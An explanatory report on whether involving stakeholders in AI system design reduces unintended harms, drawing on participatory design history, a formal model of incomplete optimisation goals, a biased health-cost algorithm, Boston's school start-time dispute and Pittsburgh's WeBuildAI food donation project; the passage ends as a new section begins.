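# Whether involving stakeholders in the design of AI systems reduces unintended harms

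## What stakeholder involvement means and how its effect could be shown

Stakeholder involvement in artificial intelligence (AI) means giving people outside the development team a say in what a system does. Nurses might help decide when a hospital alarm should sound, or tenants might comment on the rules a housing office uses to rank applications. Many of these systems are fairly simple statistical models that score, rank or flag people for a public agency, a hospital or a charity, though companies have also tried involving stakeholders in the design of chatbots. Advocates give several reasons for the practice, including a prediction that a system will cause less unintended harm if the people it affects help design it.

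The prediction that involving stakeholders reduces unintended harms is plausible but hard to check. People affected by a decision often know things that developers don't, such as which records are unreliable or what happens to a family after a wrong decision. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of an American workshop, Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan observed that involving community members early significantly raises the chance of anticipating and addressing harms before the technology is built. She based this observation on practice rather than on measured results.

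Sceptics object that participants tend to join after the important decisions have been made, that what suits them may harm others, and that developers can use their involvement to make decisions already taken look legitimate, which critics call participation-washing. Researchers who favour involvement also acknowledge a measurement problem. According to *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021), practitioners still find it hard to assess how far any participatory process achieves its goals of inclusiveness or fairness.

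### Stakeholders, affected people and harm

A stakeholder is anyone who uses, runs or pays for a system, or whom it affects. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) quotes an international engineering standard that counts any individual or organisation "having a right, share, claim, or interest in a system". This definition covers investors as well as patients, so a company can truthfully say it involved stakeholders when it spoke only to its customers.

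It seems to be common for AI practitioners to involve end users but not the other people their systems affect. When Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 practitioners, 58% said they had involved typical end users. About a third (32%) said their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved any such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. These gaps are wide, though the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because most respondents came from a paid online panel.

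Affected people are those about whom a system makes or informs decisions, whether or not they use it. For example, a parent scored by a child welfare model is affected by it but never uses it. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, including only people without AI expertise. That definition covers most affected people, but it would exclude a machine learning engineer who is denied a loan by a bank's model.

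Unintended harm is damage that the designers neither aimed for nor knowingly accepted. Under this definition, involving stakeholders can reduce unintended harm without reducing the damage itself. Suppose patients warn a hospital that a new system will miss people who speak little English, and the hospital uses it anyway. The hospital has now knowingly accepted the harm, so it no longer counts as unintended, but the patients are no better off. A fair test therefore has to measure all the damage before and after stakeholders are involved, including damage the designers foresaw.

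Much of the damage from systems that flag people comes from two kinds of error: false positives, which are people or cases the system wrongly flags, and false negatives, which are those it should have flagged but did not. Suppose 100 of a school district's 1,000 pupils will drop out unless someone helps them, and a model flags 150 pupils, including 70 of those 100. The other 80 flagged pupils are false positives, and the 30 future dropouts the model missed are false negatives. How bad the false positives look depends on the denominator, since they make up about 9% of the 900 pupils who would have stayed anyway but more than half of the pupils flagged.

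The district can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the model flags a pupil. With a lower threshold, it might flag 300 pupils and catch 90 of the 100 future dropouts. That cuts the false negatives to 10 and raises the false positives to 210. No calculation settles which threshold is better. If a flag brings free tutoring, 210 mistaken offers waste money but do little other harm. If it brings a visit from a truancy officer, pupils and parents may well prefer the higher threshold, and the district should ask them which they prefer.

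### How much say, and when

Involvement comes in degrees. The weakest is informing, where designers tell people what they are going to do. In consultation, designers ask for people's views but may ignore them. Co-design gives people a share in decisions about what the system does. With the power to refuse, those consulted can stop a system or have it withdrawn.

Scales like this go back at least to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, which distinguished token consultation from real control by citizens. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe four modes for AI projects, in which designers consult stakeholders, include them in deliberation, collaborate with them on candidate designs, or let them own the process. They note that ownership is not necessarily the right goal for every project. Most of the 80 research projects they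 reviewed were near the consulting end.

Stakeholders' power to refuse a system does not necessarily increase with their involvement in its design. A tenants' committee might be able to reject a system it had no part in designing, while a panel of co-designers might spend a year choosing a model's inputs and still be unable to stop the agency from launching it. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving communities veto rights throughout a system's life, an idea that came out of four workshops in Montréal with twenty researchers, industry practitioners and advocates.

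When stakeholders are involved matters as much as how much influence they have. In the school example, the district first decides whether to predict dropout at all or whether the money would do more good spent on buses. It then picks a goal, which might be attendance, graduation or something harder to measure. Next it decides which data to use, including whether to use disciplinary records, and sets the threshold. After launch, somebody has to watch for errors and hear complaints. Each choice narrows the ones after it, so parents who first hear of the system when the district is setting the threshold can change who bears the errors but not what the model is for. A study of homeless services, *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), likewise describes how researchers may ask people how an algorithm should rank different groups for help without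 asking whether it addresses the right problem.

Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, mapped 131 participatory AI projects and recorded the stages at which each involved people. Of these, 85 involved people in problem formulation, 72 in governance, 57 in evaluation, 37 in data collection, 16 in model training and 9 in model development. Documented involvement was therefore least common in building the models, even though some of the choices that determine which errors affect whom are made there. The map covers only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, found mostly through English and German web pages, and Mushkani warns against treating it as a census.

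### From Norwegian metalworkers to machine learning

The practice is older than its use in AI. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to study how computers were affecting its members' work, and its project ran from January 1971 to 1973. Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, called it the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without the employers. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, list its results as technology agreements, textbooks and vocational training. Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. Meanwhile, Norway's union and employers' federations ran a joint programme on industrial democracy. The programme contributed to a law, in force from 1977, under which workers should be told about planned changes to the systems governing their work and take part in designing them.

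The unions had won influence over technology, but they found that they also needed alternatives to what vendors were selling. Sjögren and Sundblad recall in *Co-operative Design* that the Nordic graphic workers' unions started a project called UTOPIA in 1981 to design newspaper layout software around their members' skills. Formal system descriptions were too abstract for the printers, so the researchers built mock-ups, with paper boxes for the mouse and the laser printer, and the workers used them to demonstrate how they did their jobs. The method spread widely, but the software never went into regular use because the vendor ran short of capital after trials at some newspapers. One of the field's formative projects therefore left almost no evidence of whether its design would have served people better.

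UTOPIA also left some people out. Women typists in the same trade had their own claim on the new technology, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig argue that the project supported the graphic workers at the expense of these women and of unskilled men.

The tradition, which came to be called participatory design, has been widely applied to AI only recently. Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, describe a "participatory turn" that followed documented harms from AI in security, justice, employment and healthcare. Of the 131 projects on Mushkani's map, 96 began in 2021 or later. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, see the conditions of the 1970s returning, now that AI automates intellectual work as earlier machines automated manual work. The parallel fits employees better than it fits people scored by a public agency. Norwegian metalworkers had a union and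 an employer who needed their labour. A family under investigation by a welfare office usually has neither, and the agency decides how much influence the family gets.

### Legitimacy, approval and harm

Bjerknes and Bratteteig restate three reasons for user participation that Niels Bjørn-Andersen and Bo Hedberg gave in 1977. The first is that participation improves the knowledge designers use to build a system. The second is that it gives people realistic expectations and reduces their resistance to change. The third is that it supports workplace democracy, because people have a right to take part in decisions that affect them.

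Arguments for involving stakeholders in AI still mix these kinds of claims, although evidence for one is not evidence for another. Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector and sorted the benefits they attribute to involvement. Sharing decision power and understanding the system's setting were each cited by 26 organisations, better anticipation of risks by 22, public understanding and trust by 16, and outside scrutiny by 15. *Which Humans?* (2025) states in a single sentence that participatory approaches help to mitigate harms and increase "the acceptability of technologies".

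One reason to involve stakeholders is legitimacy. If people have a right to a say over systems that govern their lives, involving them is right whatever the outcome, and counting errors could not show otherwise. Delgado and colleagues call this the normative motivation and distinguish it from the instrumental one, which is that participation produces better results.

There is good evidence that people like a system more, or accept it more readily, when they have had some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to rely on a model's predictions. Of those who could adjust the predictions, 73.9% chose to rely on the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. Showing people how the model worked, without letting them adjust anything, made no significant difference. But relying on a model helps only if the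 model is good, and with a bad one the same sense of control would lead more people to act on its mistakes.

Approval can also rise when decisions change little. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either in meetings of representatives or by a direct vote of the villagers. People in the villages that voted were much more satisfied, saw greater benefits in the project and were more willing to contribute to it. Voting had a much smaller effect on which projects the villages chose, so anyone who surveyed only satisfaction would have overestimated how much it changed those choices.

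Research on ordinary business software supports the same conclusion. *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (Jun He and William King, 2008) pooled 82 studies and found that user participation brought minimal to moderate benefits, with stronger effects on attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. Productivity is closer to a real outcome than satisfaction is, but it still measures the organisation's own success and can rise while people outside the organisation are made worse off.

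The dispute about unintended harm concerns only whether involving stakeholders makes a system less harmful, not whether it makes the system more legitimate or popular. A legitimate and popular system can still harm people, for example by flagging the wrong ones.

### What would count as evidence

Whether stakeholder involvement reduced harm depends on what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual). That counterfactual could be the human practice that the system replaced or the same system designed without the involvement, and the two are easy to confuse.

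Suppose caseworkers at an agency make 100 harmful errors a year. The agency consults local families on the design of a model, and after it introduces the model, errors fall to 70. The effect of the consultation depends on how many errors a model designed without it would have made. If that number is also 70, the consultation prevented none. If it is 90, the consultation prevented 20 of the 30 errors avoided. If it is 55, the consultation led to 15 more errors. The drop from 100 to 70 is the same in all three cases, so it does not show whether the consultation helped.

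Testing the effect of involvement therefore requires building the same system with and without it, ideally assigning the versions to sites at random, as in Olken's villages. Such pairs are rare because an agency that needs one system will not pay for two, and because withholding a say from half the affected people is hard to defend if one believes they have a right to it. Comparing agencies that chose to consult with agencies that didn't is cheaper but less reliable, because an agency careful enough to consult is probably also careful about testing, training and money.

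Weaker evidence can still be useful. When designers change a system because participants asked them to, an evaluator can compare the versions before and after. An evaluator can also compare similar tools at two hospitals, only one of which involved its staff in the design. Both comparisons depend on a record of what participants changed. Mushkani argues that a project's documentation should at least name the stage of involvement, the participants, the decisions they influenced and how their input became a decision.

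Because clean pairs are so scarce, judging a real case depends on four questions. The first is whom the designers asked, since "the community" may turn out to be a dozen staff members, who may care most about the errors that make work for them. The second is what changed in the system as a result. If nothing changed, involvement cannot have made the system less harmful, even if people remember the workshops warmly. The third is what anyone measured afterwards, because satisfaction, accuracy and harm are different quantities, and errors can fall for one group while rising for another. The fourth is who was absent, which a project's own records rarely show because absent people leave no comments. In UTOPIA the typists were absent, and an evaluator who interviewed only the printers would not have heard of them.

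## Why systems built around one measurable goal neglect other values

The main theoretical reason to expect stakeholder involvement to reduce harm is that an optimising system neglects values left out of its goal. The system needs a goal that a computer can calculate, so its designers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. A hospital might use cost as a proxy for illness, and a school district might use miles driven as a proxy for a good bus service. The system then improves the proxy in any way its constraints allow. Anything the proxy leaves out has no weight in the calculation, so the system will sacrifice a lot of it for a tiny gain in the proxy.

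If this argument is right, even careful and well-meaning designers will build systems that neglect things people value, and better optimisation will make this worse by finding more ways to sacrifice those things for the measured goal. Designers leave out some values because they can't measure them and others because they don't know about them. Involving the people who would be harmed is one way to find out what a goal leaves out.

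### A model of incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) puts the first part of this argument into mathematical form. In its model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person has to act through a machine whose goal includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The machine keeps changing the world to raise its score on those J attributes, and nothing else connects it to what the person wants.

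Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every unnamed attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If some of an unnamed attribute remained, the machine could raise its score by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources to increase a named attribute, so the state could not have been final.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest level of an attribute might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete goal eventually pushes the person's overall welfare below any given level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unnamed attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if the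 benefit of each further unit of resources put into an attribute shrinks towards zero. Such diminishing returns are common. When the conditions hold, changing the algorithm or the choice of named attributes does not prevent the eventual loss, as long as the goal still leaves something out.

The loss from neglecting other values can come late. In the paper's example, the designer of a content recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is extremely difficult. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement quality. Overall value rises at first, so an early evaluator would have reported a success, but it then levels off and falls as the system takes resources away from diversity and well-being.

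A small example shows how much it matters which values are named in the goal. A clinic has ten staff hours to divide among speed (seeing more patients), care (spending longer with each one) and rest for the staff. The total value is the sum of the square roots of the hours given to each, so the first hour spent on any of them adds more value than the fifth. The table shows how an optimiser would divide the hours under three different goals.

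| Attributes the goal names | Speed | Care | Rest | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Speed and care | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Speed, care and rest | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5.48 |

If the clinic consults its patients and they ask for care, the total rises from 3.16 to 4.47. Consulting the staff as well raises it to 5.48. Involving only the patients therefore improves the system but does nothing for the staff, who get no rest while the goal omits it.

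Whether a partly complete goal is an improvement also depends on what it replaces. Suppose that before the clinic had an optimiser, it informally divided its time into eight hours of speed, one of care and one of rest. That division is worth 4.83, more than the optimiser achieves when its goal includes both speed and care. A system that replaces an informal arrangement can destroy things the arrangement protected, even though nobody had written them down.

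### Why the model favours repeated updates

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to prevent the machine from changing anything not included in its goal. If the clinic freezes rest at one hour and lets the optimiser divide the other nine hours between speed and care, the total rises from 4.83 to 5.24. But designers would have to prevent effects on many things they have not listed.

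The other remedy is to keep changing the goal. At the clinic's starting point, care and rest are scarce, so an extra hour of either adds about 0.41 to the total, against 0.17 for an extra hour of speed. The goal should therefore name care and rest for now. As the optimiser moves hours out of speed, the total climbs from 4.83 to 5.46, when speed has four hours and care and rest have three each. If nobody changes the goal then, the optimiser keeps going until speed has no hours, and the total drops to 4.47. Someone therefore has to notice when speed has become scarce and change the goal.

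In the model, this remedy guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes no resources, so that whatever it takes from an unnamed attribute goes into a named one. Without that assumption, the only safe policy is to switch the machine off at once. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere when they change its goal. People must see the whole state of the world, including the attributes that the current goal ignores.

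Stakeholders could help with that last condition, because nurses will know they have stopped taking breaks even though a clinic manager may not notice. This extends the argument beyond the model, which includes only one person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave how to combine several people's preferences to future work, so their theorems don't show what to do when patients want more care and nurses want more rest.

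Asking people what they want can also introduce a mistake, because people often name a means to their goal instead of the goal itself. A family might ask a welfare agency for more home visits because it wants a safer home. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a constructed case in which a proxy gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal and a much larger one for reaching the final goal. The best strategy under that proxy is to stay at the intermediate goal indefinitely, because a long wait follows each success at the final one. An agency that added home visits to its goal might likewise get many visits and little extra safety.

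The same problem arises without computers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the problem of specifying goals for AI to an older one in economics, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can only partly observe. For example, a manager who pays staff by the number of cases they close may get quick closures and poor casework.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

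American health systems and insurers have used an algorithm with this kind of fault to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the algorithm scores patients to find those who need them most, but it does this by predicting each patient's medical costs in the coming year. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

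*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, subsequent costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Because the algorithm used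 cost as a proxy for health needs, even an accurate forecast understated the needs of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower costs, including transport, competing demands from work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Retraining the algorithm achieved less than this simulated removal of the gap. When the team trained new versions on the hospital's own data, the highest-scoring 3% of patients were 14.1% Black under a version that predicted total costs and 26.7% Black under one that predicted active chronic conditions. The second version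 was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, as its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first.

Doctors had some discretion over who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. The doctors' discretion did much less to reduce the bias than changing what the algorithm predicted.

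The researchers found the fault by analysing data, without any participatory process, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced that excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. This test used existing data, so it measured the gap in predictions and not whether any patients became healthier. The team hoped to build the new target into a later version of the product.

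Consulting patients probably would not have directly revealed the problem earlier, since no patient could see that healthier people were getting the same score. Seeing that took linked insurance and medical records for tens of thousands of people. Patients who had struggled to get treatment might still have told the designers that low spending does not mean good health. But the designers could also have learned this from published research. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, researchers had known for at least two decades that health spending on Black patients was lower than their needs would suggest. The case is strong evidence that a reasonable-looking proxy can do damage, and it shows that experts can find and correct such damage on their own.

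### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's public schools tried to optimise for several goals at once, and the plan still failed. The district worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on bus routes and school start times. The two are linked, because one bus can serve several schools only if they start at different times. The district wanted to save money, but also to let teenagers sleep later, get young children home before dark, support pupils with special needs and share out good start times more fairly.

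The resulting plan would have changed the start times of 84% of schools, according to law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m. The district published the new times in December 2017, nine months before they were due to begin. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against them, about 80 people testified at a hearing, and the district withdrew the new times the same month. It still adopted the new bus routes, which saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, but it gave up as much as $15 million in further savings.

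The district had consulted people, though less deeply than its headline figure suggests. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the school committee, put the number of people "engaged" at about 20,000. Its list includes survey responses from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, 1,660 responses to an online form, and meetings with more than 300 community members and 100 students, which add up to about 10,500. Most of the rest appears to be more than 10,000 website views.

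In the survey, people rated how much they liked each possible start time from one to seven. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but there was no consensus, and at one large elementary school every option had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. The ratings could record that a parent disliked 7:15, but not how hard it would be for the family to move there from 9:30, or how parents with children at three schools would manage.

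Consultation did influence the goals. People asked for later high school starts, earlier dismissal for young children and priority for pupils with particular needs, and the plan pursued all three. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, an article from a professional society for operations research, describes the criteria as "determined by community feedback". Families had much less say over the schedule itself. Goodman writes that the consultation did not adequately explain how the shifts would change pupils' schedules, and that families had no chance to try the model. After the announcement, one parent told WBUR (2017), a local radio station, that the policy was a "fait accompli". The district suggested options such as after-school programmes and transfers to other schools to help families cope, but did not offer to use the computer model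 again to adjust any school's time.

### Were the protesters the people the plan would have harmed?

Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab at first sided with the protesters and co-signed a newspaper article criticising the district. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he explains that he changed his mind after meeting the MIT researchers. They showed him a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all of whom were white, although white families made up about 15% of the school population. Ito concluded that the plan was much better for most people and that many of its changes went against privileged families.

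A photograph of a protest is weak evidence about who would lose. It shows who had the time and confidence to turn up, but little about how each family's mornings would change. According to the district's own analysis, as Goodman reports it, 39% of white pupils started between 8:00 and 9:00 under the old timetable. Most people wanted this slot, and under the plan about 54% of pupils in each major racial group would have had it. White pupils would have gained as a group, though many individual families, white and non-white, would have lost.

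Organisations representing families of colour also opposed the plan. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, and two allied groups supported later starts for high schools but objected to the proposed times for younger children. They calculated that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80% of Asian pupils, would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. They argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, so they would find it harder to collect a child at 1:15 or pay for care until the evening.

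These numbers may differ from the district's because the joint statement counts only elementary pupils, whereas Goodman's figures appear to cover all ages. A plan that gave good start times to teenagers and took them from young children could produce both sets of figures. The parents' group QUEST, in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times*, read the same district analysis as showing that Black, Latino, white and Asian families would all lose starts between 8:00 and 9:00. That contradicts Goodman's account unless QUEST's claim also covers only younger pupils.

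The protest probably over-represented white and wealthier families, but many families who stayed at home would have faced the same disruption with less money to deal with it. The protesters were therefore not necessarily defending a privilege at everyone else's expense. Others who stayed at home would have benefited, including teenagers who instead kept their early starts, and Ito suspects that families who were happy with the plan paid less attention to it. Since the new times never took effect, nobody could measure which group was larger or whose gains and losses mattered more.

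### Whose values the goal contains

Every AI system reflects human values, because someone has to choose its goal. The Boston dispute therefore weakens a common version of the argument, in which AI pursues efficiency while people hold values. The article Ito co-signed was headlined "Don’t blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked". Similarly, a health insurer predicts cost because it cares about cost. The old Boston timetable also reflected choices, and Ito describes it as unfair mostly to lower-income families. If a new system isn't built, the priorities in the existing practice stay in place.

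This objection is correct, but it mostly requires revising the argument. A better version is that a system serves the values of the people who set its goal and may sacrifice the values of everyone else. This version doesn't assume that machines are unusually prone to neglecting human values. It makes stakeholder involvement a question of who gets to decide, which is partly why objections to democratic control of AI also apply to stakeholder involvement.

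Efficiency is also a value, and participants often share it. One Boston student asked the district to spend less on buses and put the money into classrooms. In the clinic example, an optimiser that ignored speed would do as badly as one that ignored rest, with a total of 4.47 in either case. The problem is making efficiency the only goal, and a participatory process that rejected efficiency would also leave the goal incomplete.

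Sceptics of involvement can fairly add that experts can supply missing goals themselves. The health algorithm is one example, and school scheduling is another. Many Boston parents were upset by the size of the change, which researchers can put into a formula. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018), which came out of work with a school district, measures the burden on each school as the number of minutes its start time moves. One version of its method looks for the schedule that makes the largest burden as small as possible, so that no school's start time shifts drastically for the sake of the total. A district could use this method without surveying parents.

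But the formula also shows what experts can miss. It treats a move from 9:30 to 7:30 the same as a move from 7:30 to 9:30, and a two-hour change as the same burden at every school. For a parent on a fixed shift, the direction of the change may determine whether the family has to pay for childcare. Boston's equity analysis had a similar gap. It counted start times by race but, as the civil rights groups complained, ignored differences in how easily parents could adapt to them.

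The best reply to the claim that experts can manage alone is that affected people know of costs that the designers do not know to look for. An analyst can find a pattern in recorded data, but nobody had recorded whether a parent's employer would let them leave at one o'clock. But officials already had part of the information, because parents and teachers had told the district during the consultation that schools with early or late starts needed more childcare before and after school. This did not prevent the dispute, because officials can hear about a cost without giving it weight in the goal.

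Timing also matters, since many families could say what they would lose under the plan only once they saw an actual start time. After the announcement, Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* cited concerns from high school students and their parents about the later starts, which the groups supported, and called on the district to limit disruption to pupils' after-school activities. Goodman recommends letting people work with early versions of a model and revising it in response, much like the repeated updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favour. Goodman suggests that people in Boston might then have asked for smaller changes to the timetable, with less equity as a result. Some of the pupils badly served by the old times would have been worse off for it, whether or not their parents had come to the meetings.

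## Food donations in Pittsburgh, where stakeholders set the rules

A project in Pittsburgh gave participants a more direct role than Boston's school district had given families, whose opinions were turned into a timetable by specialists. Over a year, people connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue each built a small model of how they would hand out donated food, and a vote among the models then determined where each donation should go. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in a simulation using past donations, the models spread the donations more evenly than the charity's staff had, sent more of them to poorer neighbourhoods and slightly shortened the drives. The simulation compared the models with human dispatchers, so it doesn't show whether experts could have done as well by writing a rule on their own.

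### Donations that followed convenience

412 Food Rescue passes on food that shops, caterers and schools would otherwise throw away. When a donor calls the charity, a staff dispatcher chooses a nonprofit to receive the food, and a volunteer who has signed up through an app drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. About 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

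Lee and colleagues found that dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience and tended to pick those they remembered from recent donations. Food Rescue Hero, whose software the charity uses, describes the same pressure on dispatchers elsewhere. On a busy day, food may go to the first nonprofit that answers the phone or to one that accepts whatever it is offered. This favours organisations with someone free to take calls, and when they accept more than they need, the rest often goes to waste. Nobody had planned the skew, so it was an unintended harm, assuming the organisations left out could have used the food.

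Correcting it seemed likely to take more of the volunteers' time. Sending food to the nearest recipient keeps trips short, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food may not reach the people who need it most. The staff were unsure how to balance need against distance, so the charity was willing to let its stakeholders decide.

### How the participants' models voted

The project had 23 participants: the three staff who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The researchers paid them $10 an hour.

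The researchers first chose the factors the models could use. They had already interviewed the charity's stakeholders about fair allocation, and they kept the eight factors that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data: travel time, the number of clients a recipient serves, local access to healthy food, local income, the local poverty rate, weeks since the last donation, donations in the past three months, and whether the food was of a common type. They left out how quickly an organisation could hand out food, which stakeholders had also mentioned.

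Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor. The model multiplies each factor by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose someone's weights are 3 for poverty, −2 for travel time and 1 for the wait since the last donation, with every factor on a scale from 0 to 1. A pantry with values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 2.4 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.6. Another with values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 scores 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the model ranks it lower.

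People do not always answer consistently, so the method models each judgement as a score plus random noise and finds the weights that best fit the person's choices. If the noise for each pantry has a standard deviation of one, the person in this example would pick the higher-scoring pantry about 61% of the time. The researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the linear model was the most accurate.

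Fifteen participants also wrote a rule by hand, giving points to each factor. The researchers showed each of them their rule and the learned model without saying which was which, went through cases where the two differed, and asked which better represented their beliefs. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

People's answers depended on how the researchers asked about their values. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poorer areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and favoured short drives. She chose the model learned from her comparisons over her own rule because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

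To combine the models, the researchers used the Borda count, a voting rule in which every voter ranks all the options. The option in position *k* on a voter's list of *m* options gets *m* − *k* points. With three options, the first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. The option with the most points wins.

The groups had unequal influence. Participants proposed how to divide the votes, and on average they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly everyone gave the staff the largest share because they knew the whole operation, and nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the smallest.

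Suppose a donation could go to the nearest pantry, the one in the poorest area, or the one that has waited longest, and that the members of each group agree with one another.

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Nearest | Longest wait | Poorest area |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Poorest area | Longest wait | Nearest |
| Volunteers | 19 | Poorest area | Longest wait | Nearest |
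| Donors | 11 | Longest wait | Poorest area | Nearest |

The pantry that has waited longest gets 46 + 24 + 19 + (2 × 11) = 111 points. The one in the poorest area gets (2 × 24) + (2 × 19) + 11 = 97, and the nearest gets 2 × 46 = 92. The pantry that has waited longest wins, even though only the donors ranked it first, because everyone else ranked it second.

The division of votes matters in this example. If each of the 23 participants had an equal vote, the pantry in the poorest area would win by 34 points to 29. In the project, three staff members shared 46 votes, or about 15 each, while eight people from recipient organisations shared 24, or three each. The staff, whose habits had produced the skew, therefore had the most say in correcting it. Participants had agreed to this division, but it affected which values the system favoured, because the staff's models put more weight on travel time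 and the last donation than other groups' models did.

The software showed a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients and explained how each stakeholder group had ranked them, but the dispatcher made the final choice. The stakeholders helped design the system but had no veto, since the charity could ignore or replace the ranking.

### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the voting models on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared the results with the dispatchers' actual choices. There were 380 eligible recipients. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation receives them all.

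| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median local poverty rate, per donation | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median local income, per donation | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

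The charity had worried that distributing donations more fairly would mean longer drives, but the median distance fell by about a tenth. The dispatchers' shortcuts had apparently saved them time without saving the drivers any, which left room to improve both fairness and distance. That might not be true at a charity that already planned its routes carefully.

Donations did shift towards poorer areas, but this change was much smaller than the gain in evenness across organisations. That evenness is also an imperfect measure of fairness between people. The recipients included an after-school programme with 20 clients a month and a food pantry with 500, and giving both the same number of donations would give each child at the programme far more food than each pantry client. Participants disagreed about whether to favour larger or smaller organisations.

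The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or did not take the type of food on offer. But the researchers also could not tell from the records whether the remaining recipients would have accepted the donations, whether volunteers would have accepted the new routes, or whether dispatchers would have followed the recommendations. If small pantries often had to refuse donations, the real distribution would have been less even than the simulated one.

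### Who was missing

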